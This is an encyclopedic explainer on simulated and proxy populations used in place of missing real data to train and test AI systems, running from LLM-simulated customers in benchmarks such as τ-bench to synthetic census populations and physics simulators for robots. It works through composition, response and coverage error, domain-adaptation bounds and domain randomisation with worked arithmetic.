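# Simulated and proxy populations as substitutes for missing data in training and testing AI

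## What stand-in populations are and why they are used

A stand-in population is a set of simulated or borrowed cases that developers use in place of the people or situations an AI model will encounter after release. It may consist of crowd workers who pretend to be customers, artificial residents whose ages and jobs match a census, a computer model of a robot and the room around it, or characters that a language model acts out. Developers use stand-ins to train and test models when they have no data from the real population. Traffic researchers were already building artificial city populations in the 1990s, and language models have since made simulated people so cheap to produce that companies sell access to them by the hundred thousand.

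Suppose an online shop that sells household goods in the United States wants an AI assistant to handle returns, exchanges and complaints, and plans to open in Japan the same year. The shop has several years of chat logs between American customers and human staff. It has no records of Japanese customers or of anyone talking to the assistant, which does not exist yet. It still needs data to train the assistant, and it wants to know before launch how often the assistant will make mistakes.

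Training data are the examples a model learns from. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit those examples or earn a high grade. Test data are examples that developers keep out of training and later use to score the model. The deployment population is everyone and everything the model will be used on after release, which for the shop means every customer who opens a chat window after launch, in either country. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests for one form of distribution shift, states the general aim that models should do well on the varied inputs of the real world as well as on new samples from a familiar dataset.

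Holding back a tenth of the American logs as test data would not help the shop much, since a good score would show only that the assistant can handle customers like the ones in the logs. The logs also cannot show how a customer would respond to the assistant, because the customers in them were replying to a human employee. To test a conversation, the shop needs someone who can reply to the assistant.

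*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model as a simulated user, which means that the model plays the human side of a conversation. The benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has 115 tasks for a retail shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the simulated user receives a written instruction that the assistant never sees. In one, it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The shop's rules permit a single return or exchange per delivered order, so the one correct outcome is a refund for the bottle. A program then checks that the shop's database records exactly this, and that the assistant's messages contained the figures 54.04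 and 41.64. The database check does not show whether an indebted, unhappy person would write what the language model writes.

### Why the data are missing

The simplest reason to use a stand-in population is that a new product, such as the shop's assistant, has no users yet. Firms have the same problem with ordinary goods. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Spindrift, a sparkling water maker, worked with Aaru, a startup that sells simulated consumers, before launching its first still tea.

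Some groups seldom appear in data because they are small or avoid researchers. Simile, another seller of simulated people, advertises "niche populations" and "hard to engage groups". Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh says the group clients most often want to survey is users of GLP-1 drugs (weight-loss and diabetes medicines), some of whom hide the treatment even from their families.

No data exist yet on future events. The shop cannot observe next December's rush, and a health agency cannot observe how a new epidemic will develop. *SPEW* (Gallagher, Richardson and colleagues, 2017), which presents software for generating artificial populations, gives Ebola, dengue and Zika as examples of outbreaks where simulation is useful because so little information exists at the start.

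In other cases the data exist or could be collected, but risk, privacy or expense keeps developers from using them. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), on an AI sales agent, gives high operational risk and sparse feedback as the reasons for not training on real customers. A half-trained agent could lose the firm customers. Privacy limits access to other records. Gallagher and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau suppresses some counts for its smallest areas and that its detailed individual records typically cover about 1% of the population. Collecting data can also be slow and expensive. Ernst & Young, by Roytburg's account, spent six months surveying 3,600 people in 30 countries for a single study of wealth.

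### What can take the place of real customers

The shop could pay crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to play its customers. These workers are real people, but they aren't the shop's customers and have no broken chair or refund at stake. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) says that conversations should ideally come from the "true population of users", but that ethics and limited resources push researchers towards hired participants who follow instructions. *Beyond Turing* (2019) attributes the problem to payment, because workers earn their fee by finishing the task, and says that real users respond in very different ways. It contrasts paid workers with the callers to Let's Go, a telephone line for bus information in the Pittsburgh area, which recorded more than 170,000 conversations with actual users over 11 years of daily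 service. A shop about to launch has no such archive. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) gives a similar caution about its own results, which came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Studies that compare simulated users with "real" ones may use stand-ins for the real users too. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people on Prolific, a crowd-work platform, to play the customer in τ-bench by acting out the benchmark's instructions. The paper describes them as representing one mostly English-speaking US population. These participants are a much closer stand-in for actual customers than a language model is.

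A population can also be calculated from census data. A census office typically publishes detailed records for a small anonymous sample of households, with only a rough location, and separately publishes totals for each neighbourhood, such as the number of people over 65 or the number of four-person households. The calculation fills each neighbourhood with copies of sampled households so that its totals match the published ones. *Epicast 2.0* (2025), a model of respiratory epidemics, contains about 324 million artificial US residents of this kind, each with 25 attributes such as age, income, school grade and commuting behaviour.

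In *Synthetic populations for epidemic, demographic and mobility modeling*, Torre, Artigues and colleagues (2026) built populations for Spain, France and Italy in stages. They drew household types from local statistics, gave each member an age and sex, placed the household on the map, and used commuting flows to assign people to a workplace or school. One attraction of such a population is privacy, since it mirrors the real population's statistics without exposing any real person. Their total differs from the official one by 0.04% for Spain and 2.5% for metropolitan France. These comparisons test only the number of people, not how any of them would behave if, for example, a parcel failed to arrive. When the missing data describe a physical situation, developers instead use mechanics and optics to compute details such as how fast a wheel turns or how much light falls on a sensor.

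The newest substitute is a simulated person played by a language model. The developer writes a persona, a description of someone's age, circumstances, temperament and wishes, and instructs the model to answer as that person would. Surveying many personas is called silicon sampling. A persona based on detailed data about one real individual is called a digital twin. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), which reports on the work of Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, places quickly invented personas at the least accurate end of a range and digital twins at the most accurate end, where the legal and computing difficulties are also greatest. Many products combine methods. Aaru, for example, gives each simulated person an age, income, gender and postcode so that the group matches a real population's statistics, and then surveys the group.

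### Training on a stand-in and scoring on one

τ-bench uses simulated customers only to evaluate the assistant. Other developers train the assistant with them, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns to favour those that receive higher rewards. The sales agent in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* practises on a simulated customer whose next message depends on the conversation so far and on a fixed persona, such as "price-sensitive" or "skeptical". In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the language model that plays the customer also gives a satisfaction rating with each reply.

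A flaw in the simulated customer causes different problems in testing and training. If the simulated customer is too patient, testing an assistant with it produces a score that is too high, which the shop can correct later by testing with people. An assistant trained with it adapts to that patience and may pick up habits that fail with real customers.

### How far the shop is from its records

The shop can know more or less about its future customers. In the mildest case, every group in the test also occurs in training, but in a different share. For example, customers over 65 might have written 5% of the old chats but will write 25% of the new ones, so the shop has some records of them, though few. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, calls this subpopulation shift. A good average can hide poor results for a small group, so researchers typically try to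 lower the error on whichever group has the worst results.

Known groups can also face new situations. Americans who have returned water bottles for years may face a safety recall of a space heater, and the logs contain no examples of how they write when they are frightened. Talking to a machine where they expect an employee is also new to them. *WILDS* describes a similar problem called domain generalization, in which, for example, a model is trained on data from some hospitals and tested on data from another. The old and new settings are usually similar, because the problem would otherwise be intractable.

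Some groups and situations have no records at all, including the shop's Japanese customers. *BREEDS* measures how well models cope with subpopulations absent from their training data. The researchers can run these experiments because they have data on the missing groups and merely withhold it from the model. The shop has no such data, so it has nothing to check its results against. A simulated user does not automatically fill the gap. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart of τ-bench, criticises the original as English-centric. It also criticises an extension to five other languages for relying mainly on machine translation, which makes the conversations unnatural. If Mei Davis is translated into Japanese, she may well still have an American shopper's expectations about refunds. The farther the shop moves from its records, the more of the stand-in is assumption, and the errors change from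 wrong proportions to wrong behaviour to missing groups.

### From traffic models to personas

*Creating synthetic baseline populations* (Beckman, Baggerly and McKay, 1996) combined tables from the 1990 US census with a sample of household records to produce artificial households for travel models. TRANSIMS, a traffic simulation from Los Alamos, used this method. Researchers there recalled in Scientific American that the simulation began as a way to study the effects of building or rerouting roads. They then used its simulated city, Portland, Oregon, as the basis for an epidemic model, EpiSims. By 2017, Gallagher and colleagues had generated more than five billion artificial people across about 70 countries, and Torre and colleagues write that models of this kind played a central role in government decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

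Designers of dialogue systems needed simulated users long before programs could write fluently. *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) begins its history with a 1997 statistical model that predicted the user's next action from the system's actions but could not keep to a consistent goal. Rule-based simulators of the 2000s addressed this problem. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a simulator that picks a random goal, hides it from the system under test, and keeps a stack of things still to say, which it updates after every turn. The same survey identifies the difference between simulated and human users as the main limitation of training on simulated ones.

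Roboticists were already arguing in the early 1990s about the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in reality, now known as the sim-to-real gap. Evolving a robot's control program takes many trials, and real trials are slow, so researchers ran them in simulation. Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots". In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey moved programs from a simulator to a small two-wheeled robot and found very good agreement between simulated and real behaviour when the simulator included realistic amounts of noise. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the term "sim-to-real gap" for simulated customers.

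The latest stand-ins are personas played by language models. In 2023 Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student at Stanford, co-wrote a paper in which AI characters dated and went to work in a world resembling the game The Sims, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). Lisa Argyle and colleagues published a paper on simulating human samples with language models the same year. That paper is first on the reading list in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), a sceptical essay in which Recht counts "hundreds of research papers" on the idea by October 2026. *MUSE* (2026), on simulated Chinese users, attributes the change to language models' ability to play a role on instruction, whereas older simulators depended on a fixed dialogue workflow.

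### Present uses

Park now runs Simile, which raised $200 million in July 2026. The company built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and later added data from the polling firm Gallup and others. In 2025, the pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to find out how to get people to take their medicine. Simile promises clients faster and cheaper answers than market research, and says it is 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the question and the population.

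Aaru, whose clients include McDonald's and Bayer, argues that simulated people can be more truthful than real ones. According to Koh, 82% of respondents in the Ernst & Young survey said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. He says actual retention is 20% to 30%, and the figure from Aaru's simulated respondents was roughly 40%. Aaru chose this example itself. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

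Political campaigns are a newer market for simulated focus groups of voters. Karpas summarises the rules Novelli's team has drawn up for using these. Under these rules, a party may try out a message on simulated voters in an internal meeting, where a mistake is easy to reverse. It should not use them to learn how people feel about an issue or make sense of politics, or let them decide whether it enters an alliance.

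## What a stand-in can establish about conditions nobody has observed

The shop can score its assistant on simulated customers before any real customer uses it. Three kinds of error can make that score differ from the one the assistant would get after launch, and simple arithmetic shows how each works.

Suppose 90% of the simulated customers are fluent and write complete, orderly messages, while the other 10% are halting: they write in fragments, break off and correct themselves. If the assistant succeeds with 85% of the fluent customers and 50% of the halting ones, its simulated score, weighted by each group's share, is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5%.

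If 60% of real customers are fluent and 40% are halting, and the success rates within the groups stay the same, the real score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71%. The 10.5-point difference is composition error, which arises when a stand-in contains the right groups in the wrong proportions. The shop can remove it without running another conversation if it knows the real proportions.

Real halting customers may also behave differently from simulated ones. A language model playing a halting customer might supply the order number when asked, where a real person would give up looking for it. If the assistant succeeds with only 35% of real halting customers, the score falls to 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 35 = 65%. This is response error, in which members of a group act differently in the stand-in than in reality. Changing the proportions cannot correct it, because the 50% estimate for halting customers is wrong.

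Finally, a simulation may have coverage error, meaning that it leaves out some group of real customers, such as people who switch between two languages in one message. Suppose this group makes up a tenth of real customers and the 65% score holds only for the other nine tenths. The assistant might fail with all of the missing customers or succeed with all of them, so the real score lies somewhere between 58.5% (0.9 × 65) and 68.5%. The simulation provides no evidence about where in that range it falls.

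### Reweighting and its two conditions

The step from 81.5% to 71% is an example of importance weighting, which makes a simulated case count for more or less depending on how common its kind is in reality. Let q(g) be the share of group g in the simulation and p(g) its share in the deployment population. Every simulated conversation from that group then gets the weight

w(g) = p(g) / q(g).

Here a fluent conversation gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and a halting one gets 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The weighted average of the simulated results is 71%.

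The method needs overlap, so every group in the deployment population must also occur in the simulation. If q(g) is zero for a group, its weight is infinite and there are no conversations to apply it to. The method also needs people in the same group to behave the same way in both populations. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of difference between populations covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the same point about personas grouped by sex, age and region, noting that even when every group has the right number of personas, the estimates stay biased if real people in that group answer differently.

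The two conditions are hard to meet together. Narrower groups make it more plausible that their members behave alike, but more of those groups will have few simulated members or none. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that those few members then get very large weights, and the average behaves as if it came from far fewer cases. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the weights above, 1,000 simulated conversations have an effective sample size of 500. If only 1% of the simulated customers had been halting, each of those ten conversations would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be about 61. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends using fewer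 features before weighting. That raises the effective sample size, but it also makes the groups broader, which can put unlike people together.

### A bound on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can do in a population it was not trained on. Their theory covers yes-or-no classifiers. The shop's assistant might contain one, for example a rule h that decides whether a message needs a human employee. Let S(h) be the share of simulated messages that h gets wrong, and R(h) the share of real ones. Leaving aside sampling error,

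R(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + λ.

The term d measures how much the simulated and real messages differ in ways that the kind of rule the developer is using can detect. Any two such rules disagree on some share of the simulated messages and some share of the real ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair. The term λ (lambda) is the combined error, S(h\*) + R(h\*), of the rule h\* for which that sum is smallest.

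The proof compares h with h\*. On real messages, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than the rate on simulated messages. On simulated messages, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most S(h) + S(h\*) of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

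Before the launch in Japan, the shop has no real messages, so it can measure only one of the three terms, S(h), which it gets from its simulation. Estimating d requires real messages, though they don't have to be labeled. The shop would train a second classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones, and if the best such classifier does hardly better than guessing, d is small. λ is harder still to estimate because it contains R(h\*), an error rate on real messages, and measuring that requires real messages with correct labels.

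λ matters when the same words call for different decisions. Suppose "it's fine, thank you" ends most complaints in one country but in another often comes from a customer who is still annoyed and won't buy again. No single rule then handles that message well in both places. Simulated messages could match the real ones word for word, making d zero, and the classifier would still fail. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* constructs a case of this type, in which matched inputs and a low error on the source population do not lead to success on the target.

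The bound seldom yields a useful number. Estimating d from m unlabelled messages per population adds a further term,

4 × √[(2k ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where k is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted rules are, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For fairly simple rules (k = 10), 10,000 messages from each population and δ = 5%, this term alone is 0.57, or 57 percentage points. The bound is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to know.

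### Where no learning method can succeed

The bound might be loose only because it describes a naive method, one that trains on the source without adjusting for the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined whether any method could do better. Their learner has labelled cases from the source population and unlabelled cases from the target, which is more than the shop has. A small d and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed, but if only one of them is small, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift.

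In one of their examples, cases lie at closely spaced points on a line. The source population occupies the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. No point occurs in both populations, so no input has two different labels, and covariate shift holds trivially. Rules that cut the line at a single point can hardly distinguish the populations, so d is tiny. Yet the cut that labels every source point correctly mislabels almost all of the target.

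The general proof constructs two possible worlds with identical source data and identical unlabelled target data, but opposite correct labels for the target cases. Any rule the learner produces has error rates in the two worlds that add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, no better than tossing a coin. More data of the same kind does not help the learner tell which world it is in.

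Reweighting has the same weakness. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two tasks that look the same to the learner and differ only in the unseen target labels. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other, where the covariate shift assumption fails.

These are worst cases, and actual customers do not choose their behaviour to defeat a classifier. The same paper says that adaptation to new populations clearly works in practice. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on such data alone, so any guarantee must also rest on an assumption about how the populations are related. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) notes that most such assumptions are untestable in practice. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the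 amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also prove that unlabelled cases from the target population help and can make up most of the data. A few thousand Japanese customer messages would therefore be valuable to the shop even without labels.

### How small errors build up over a conversation

A simulated customer's reply affects what the assistant writes next, which affects the customer's next reply, so errors accumulate. Suppose that at some point in a conversation 5% of real customers would demand a manager and 95% would accept an exchange, compared with 3% and 97% of simulated customers. The mismatch at that point is 2 percentage points.

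Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that if the mismatch is never more than m in any turn, the simulated and real distributions of situations after t turns overlap by at least (1 − m)ᵗ. With a 2% mismatch and ten turns, the overlap is at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so up to about 18% of the probability can be assigned to the wrong situations, and the success rate can be off by as many percentage points. A simulated score of 81.5% would be compatible with a real one from about 63% to nearly 100%. The true difference may be much smaller, since errors in different turns can cancel out.

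This result improves on the simulation lemma of reinforcement learning, which limits how far an agent's expected reward in a model of the world can differ from its reward in the world itself. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, reduces the value of each later reward. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). If the model's predicted reward is off by at most r at each step, the original lemma limits the error in the total to

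r/(1 − γ) + γm/(1 − γ)².

The squared term makes the limit grow quickly when the agent looks far ahead. With r = 0, m = 2% and γ = 0.9, the lemma allows an error of 1.8 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 it allows 198 out of a possible 100, which is no limit at all. The original proof in effect lets the model misplace a fresh 2% at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr keep track of the remaining overlap and obtain

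1/(1 − γ) − (1 − r)/(1 − γ(1 − m)),

or about 1.5 and 66 in the two cases. They also construct a pair of environments in which the error is exactly this large, so no general bound can be tighter.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. It also notes that the lemma uses the largest error over all situations and actions, which is hard to assess. The shop would need the 2% to hold wherever its assistant might take the conversation, including just after a bad misunderstanding, and a good average match on ordinary conversations does not establish that.

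The possible loss doubles when developers train on the simulator, because its scores can be too low for the assistant that would be best in reality and too high for the one that training selects, each by as much as the bound. In the ten-turn example, the selected assistant could therefore fall about 37 percentage points short of the best one.

### Why more simulated people do not remove bias

Since simulated customers are cheap, the shop could run 100,000 conversations instead of 100. The expected squared error of an average is

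bias² + σ²/n,

where n is the number of conversations, σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of a single result, and bias is the gap between the average that the simulator would give in the long run and the true one. Only the second part shrinks as n grows. In the opening example the simulator's long-run score is 81.5%, and the true score with composition and response error is 65%. With 100 conversations, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. With 100,000 it runs from 81.3% to 81.7%. Both intervals miss the truth, and the second makes the wrong answer look exact. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proves a related result for surveys: a valid interval has to be wide enough to cover the discrepancy between real and synthetic answers, however many respondents the model simulates.

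The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, explains why the extra conversations cannot help. Let X stand for the facts about real customers, D for the data that went into the simulator, and Z for everything the simulator produces. Mutual information, written I(X;Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If the simulator has no access to real customers except through D, then

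I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof that Z cannot carry more information about X than D does. The information that D and Z together carry about X equals what D carries plus whatever Z adds once D is known. Z adds nothing, because it was made from D and random numbers unrelated to X. The pair therefore carries only as much as D, and Z alone cannot carry more than the pair.

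Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, reach the same conclusion using Fisher information, which determines how precisely a sample can estimate an unknown quantity. They compare synthetic data to the bootstrap, in which statisticians draw repeatedly from their own sample. A million redraws from a survey of 50 people are not as good as a survey of a million people.

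A language model may still contain information about the shop's customers, because D includes all the text the model learned from, which may contain many complaints by halting or Japanese customers. The inequality puts a ceiling on this information but doesn't specify how high it is. Dale and colleagues note that recipients of synthetic data have no guarantee of learning much from them unless they know how many relevant real cases went into the generator. A shop that rents a language model usually can't find this out.

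Physics offers a partial counterexample. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, found that when a generator trained on N simulated events produces more than N, the larger sample can improve statistical significance, even though its information content is unchanged and the resolution of its variables is no better. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) attributes any benefit of this kind to smoothing. A generator that smooths out random bumps in a small sample may give a better estimate than the raw sample, but only if the true distribution is smooth.

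New information can enter a simulation from outside. Li and colleagues show that an external signal S, such as a program that checks answers, raises the ceiling by I(X;S|D), the information the signal adds to what D already contains. Such signals let models improve at mathematics and programming by practising on their own attempts. Li and colleagues also describe a model without such a signal, which judged other models' answers and repeatedly trained on its own verdicts. It rejected more and more answers until it rejected nearly all of them, though the answers had not changed. The database check in τ-bench is an external signal about refunds, but not about how customers write.

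### Carrying a result over to a new population

The shop may also want to know whether a change will work, for example whether the assistant should ask one question at a time. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, studied when the effect found in one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z age. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P′ for those in New York, and do(x) to show that the experimenter assigns the treatment. The formula is

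P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z), summed over all ages z.

To estimate a treatment's effect in New York from a trial in another city, researchers can reweight the effect for each age group by New York's age distribution. The estimate is correct only if people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim draw such assumptions in a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and an extra marker points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In this example, age has a marker, but the outcome has none because people of the same age are assumed to respond alike. If every variable had a marker, none of the trial's findings would carry over to New York.

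A second example shows why researchers cannot choose the right formula from statistics alone. Suppose they recorded language skill but not age, and skill is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. Skill turns out to differ between the cities. New Yorkers may be the same age as Angelenos but have learned the language earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If they are older, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data fit both explanations. The shop could have the same problem with its "halting" group. If halting Americans are mostly typing on phones while halting Japanese customers are mostly unsure how to address a machine, asking one question at a time may help the Americans but not the Japanese customers.

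Experiments on simulated customers measure effects on a language model's output. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats this output as a surrogate for the human outcome, much as a drug trial may measure cholesterol in place of heart disease. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that simulated experiments can also be confounded, so the change being tested may not be what caused the difference in output. For example, a prompt that mentions free returns might also lead the model to play a wealthier customer.

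### Filling gaps with knowledge

A stand-in can establish very little about unobserved conditions without assumptions. The same is true of any inference from one population to another, and the assumptions can be well founded. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they want the assumptions stated so that others can examine them.

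Dale and colleagues likewise treat synthetic data as a way to put prior knowledge into a model. Suppose a recording device drops every second head in a series of coin tosses. An analyst who knows about the fault can add the missing heads, and this knowledge makes the completed data a better guide than the original record. Similarly, developers who rotate photographs to train an image classifier use the knowledge that a rotated cat is still a cat. Dale and colleagues also cite physics-based synthetic data, which help to reconstruct images from MRI scans.

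Physics is an especially good source of knowledge about unobserved conditions because its laws have passed tests across a wide range of conditions. An engineer can calculate how a robot's arm will move with a load nobody has yet placed on it. Some quantities, such as the friction of a particular floor, remain uncertain, so robot developers often vary them across many simulations, a technique called domain randomisation. There is no comparably tested law for how a customer will reply to a confusing message from a machine.

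Weaker knowledge can still narrow the range of possible scores. In the opening example, the missing tenth of customers left the real score anywhere between 58.5% and 68.5%. If the shop has good reason to think that the assistant will succeed with these customers no more often than with halting ones, at 35%, the upper limit falls to 62%. The new limit is only as reliable as the reason behind it. A small sample of real conversations could test that limit, but simulating more customers cannot.

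## Simulated worlds for robots and vehicles

A physics simulator calculates how bodies move when forces act on them. Robot developers enter the lengths, masses and joints of a machine, and the simulator calculates where every part goes next, hundreds of times per simulated second. A controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, can then practise on the simulated machine before it runs the real one. The stand-in population here consists mostly of situations, such as floors, loads, objects and camera views, though for cars it also includes other road users.

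### From simulator to machine

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Training ran in a loop. The controller, a small neural network, took the simulated robot's recent state as input and output a target position for each of its 12 joints. A model of the motors converted the targets into torques (turning forces), and the simulator calculated the robot's next position, including any contact between its feet and the ground. A reward scored the result, for example by how closely the robot kept to the commanded speed, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network to increase the reward. On an ordinary desktop computer, the simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time and completed about 250 million steps in four hours. The team then copied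 the trained network to the real robot.

The real robot and its surroundings differ from the simulated ones. The robot's feet may slip on a smoother floor. Its motors respond late and deliver a different torque from the one commanded, and its software adds delays. Its cameras pick up glare and textures that were missing from the simulation. People or vehicles nearby may move in ways nobody programmed. *Physical AI* (2026) also includes errors in how the goal is defined. A simulator may count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture.

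Small errors can build up from step to step, as they can in a conversation. *Physical AI* recommends finding the source of a mismatch between simulation and reality before changing anything, because each kind of mismatch needs a different remedy. Engineers can send the same commands to the simulated and real machines and compare their movements. If the movements match but the robot fails with unfamiliar objects or layouts, the problem is more likely to be the situations it was trained on.

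### Fitting the simulator to measurements

In system identification, engineers adjust the simulator's settings until its movements match recordings of the real machine. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for two robot arms. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured the average distance between the real and simulated positions of the gripper,

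(1/T) × Σ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖, summed over the T moments of the recording,

plus a similar term for its rotation. A search program then tried different values for the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the total was as small as it could make it. The recordings came from existing public datasets, so the team had to collect nothing new.

Fitting fails when the simulator has no setting for an effect. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) gives examples such as parts that bend, play in the gears, wear and fluids. Motors are often the hardest to model. Those in the ANYmal robot combine springs with several layers of control software, and an earlier attempt to describe them in equations needed nearly a hundred parameters.

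Hwangbo and colleagues trained a neural network to model the motors instead. They recorded the robot's 12 identical motors for less than four minutes while moving its feet up and down at many speeds and pushing it by hand, which gave more than a million samples. On readings kept out of training, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.74 newton-metres on average, against 3.55 for an idealised motor model that responds instantly. The controller trained with this network reached 1.5 metres per second on the real robot and 1.58 in simulation, and beat the robot's previous speed record by 25%. Controllers trained with the idealised model, or with motor equations that the team had tuned for more than a week, fell before completing a single step.

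A learned motor model is reliable only for movements like the recorded ones. Its error rose to 0.97 newton-metres on movements produced by the trained controllers, still far below the idealised motor's error of 5.74. When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot shook unnaturally during training. The method also treats each motor separately, which might not work for hydraulic joints that draw on a shared pressure store.

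### Domain randomisation

Even after these measurements, Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to 20% in the masses and balance of the robot's parts. They therefore trained the controller on 30 versions of the robot, with masses varied by up to 15% and centres of mass shifted by up to 2 centimetres. This is domain randomisation. Let ξ (xi) be one choice of simulator settings, ν (nu) the distribution from which the developer draws them, and V(π, ξ) the total reward that controller π collects on average under those settings. Training looks for the controller that maximises

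E[V(π, ξ)], the average over settings ξ drawn from ν.

The program draws new settings at the start of each practice run. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes the method as a guard against overfitting to any single simulator. It also reports a consensus that more accurate simulators alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality.

Tobin and colleagues showed in 2017 that the simulated images need not look real. They trained networks to locate a geometric object on a table from one camera image. A crude renderer produced the training images, covering every surface with random colours, gradients or checks, varying the lights and camera position at random, and adding up to ten distracting objects. They hoped that with enough variety, a real photograph would be one more variation. On 480 real photographs, the networks located the objects with an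 average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

Some kinds of variety mattered more than others. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving the distracting objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Random noise in the images made almost no difference.

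A year later, OpenAI applied the method to movement. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another without dropping it. Their simulator was rough. The real hand has soft contact surfaces and pulls its joints with tendons, but the simulated hand was rigid and turned its joints directly. The team varied the mass of the block and the hand's parts from half to one and a half times the measured value, friction by 30% either way, and joint damping by a factor of about three. They also added delays, play in the motors and small random pushes. They gave the controller no readings from the hand's touch sensors, which would have been hard to simulate.

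The controller managed a median of 50 successful rotations in a row in simulation, the maximum the test allowed, and 13 on the real hand. The real-hand median was zero when training used no randomisation, and 2 when it left out only the varied physics or only the added delays and similar effects. Each figure comes from only ten trials, which for the full method ranged from 1 to 50 rotations, but the difference between 13 and zero is too large to attribute to chance.

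Randomisation made training much slower. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience in a single simulator (1.5 hours on OpenAI's computers) and about a hundred years with all the variations (50 hours). Randomisation also failed where nobody had thought to vary something. The hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because the team had not varied anything to do with rolling.

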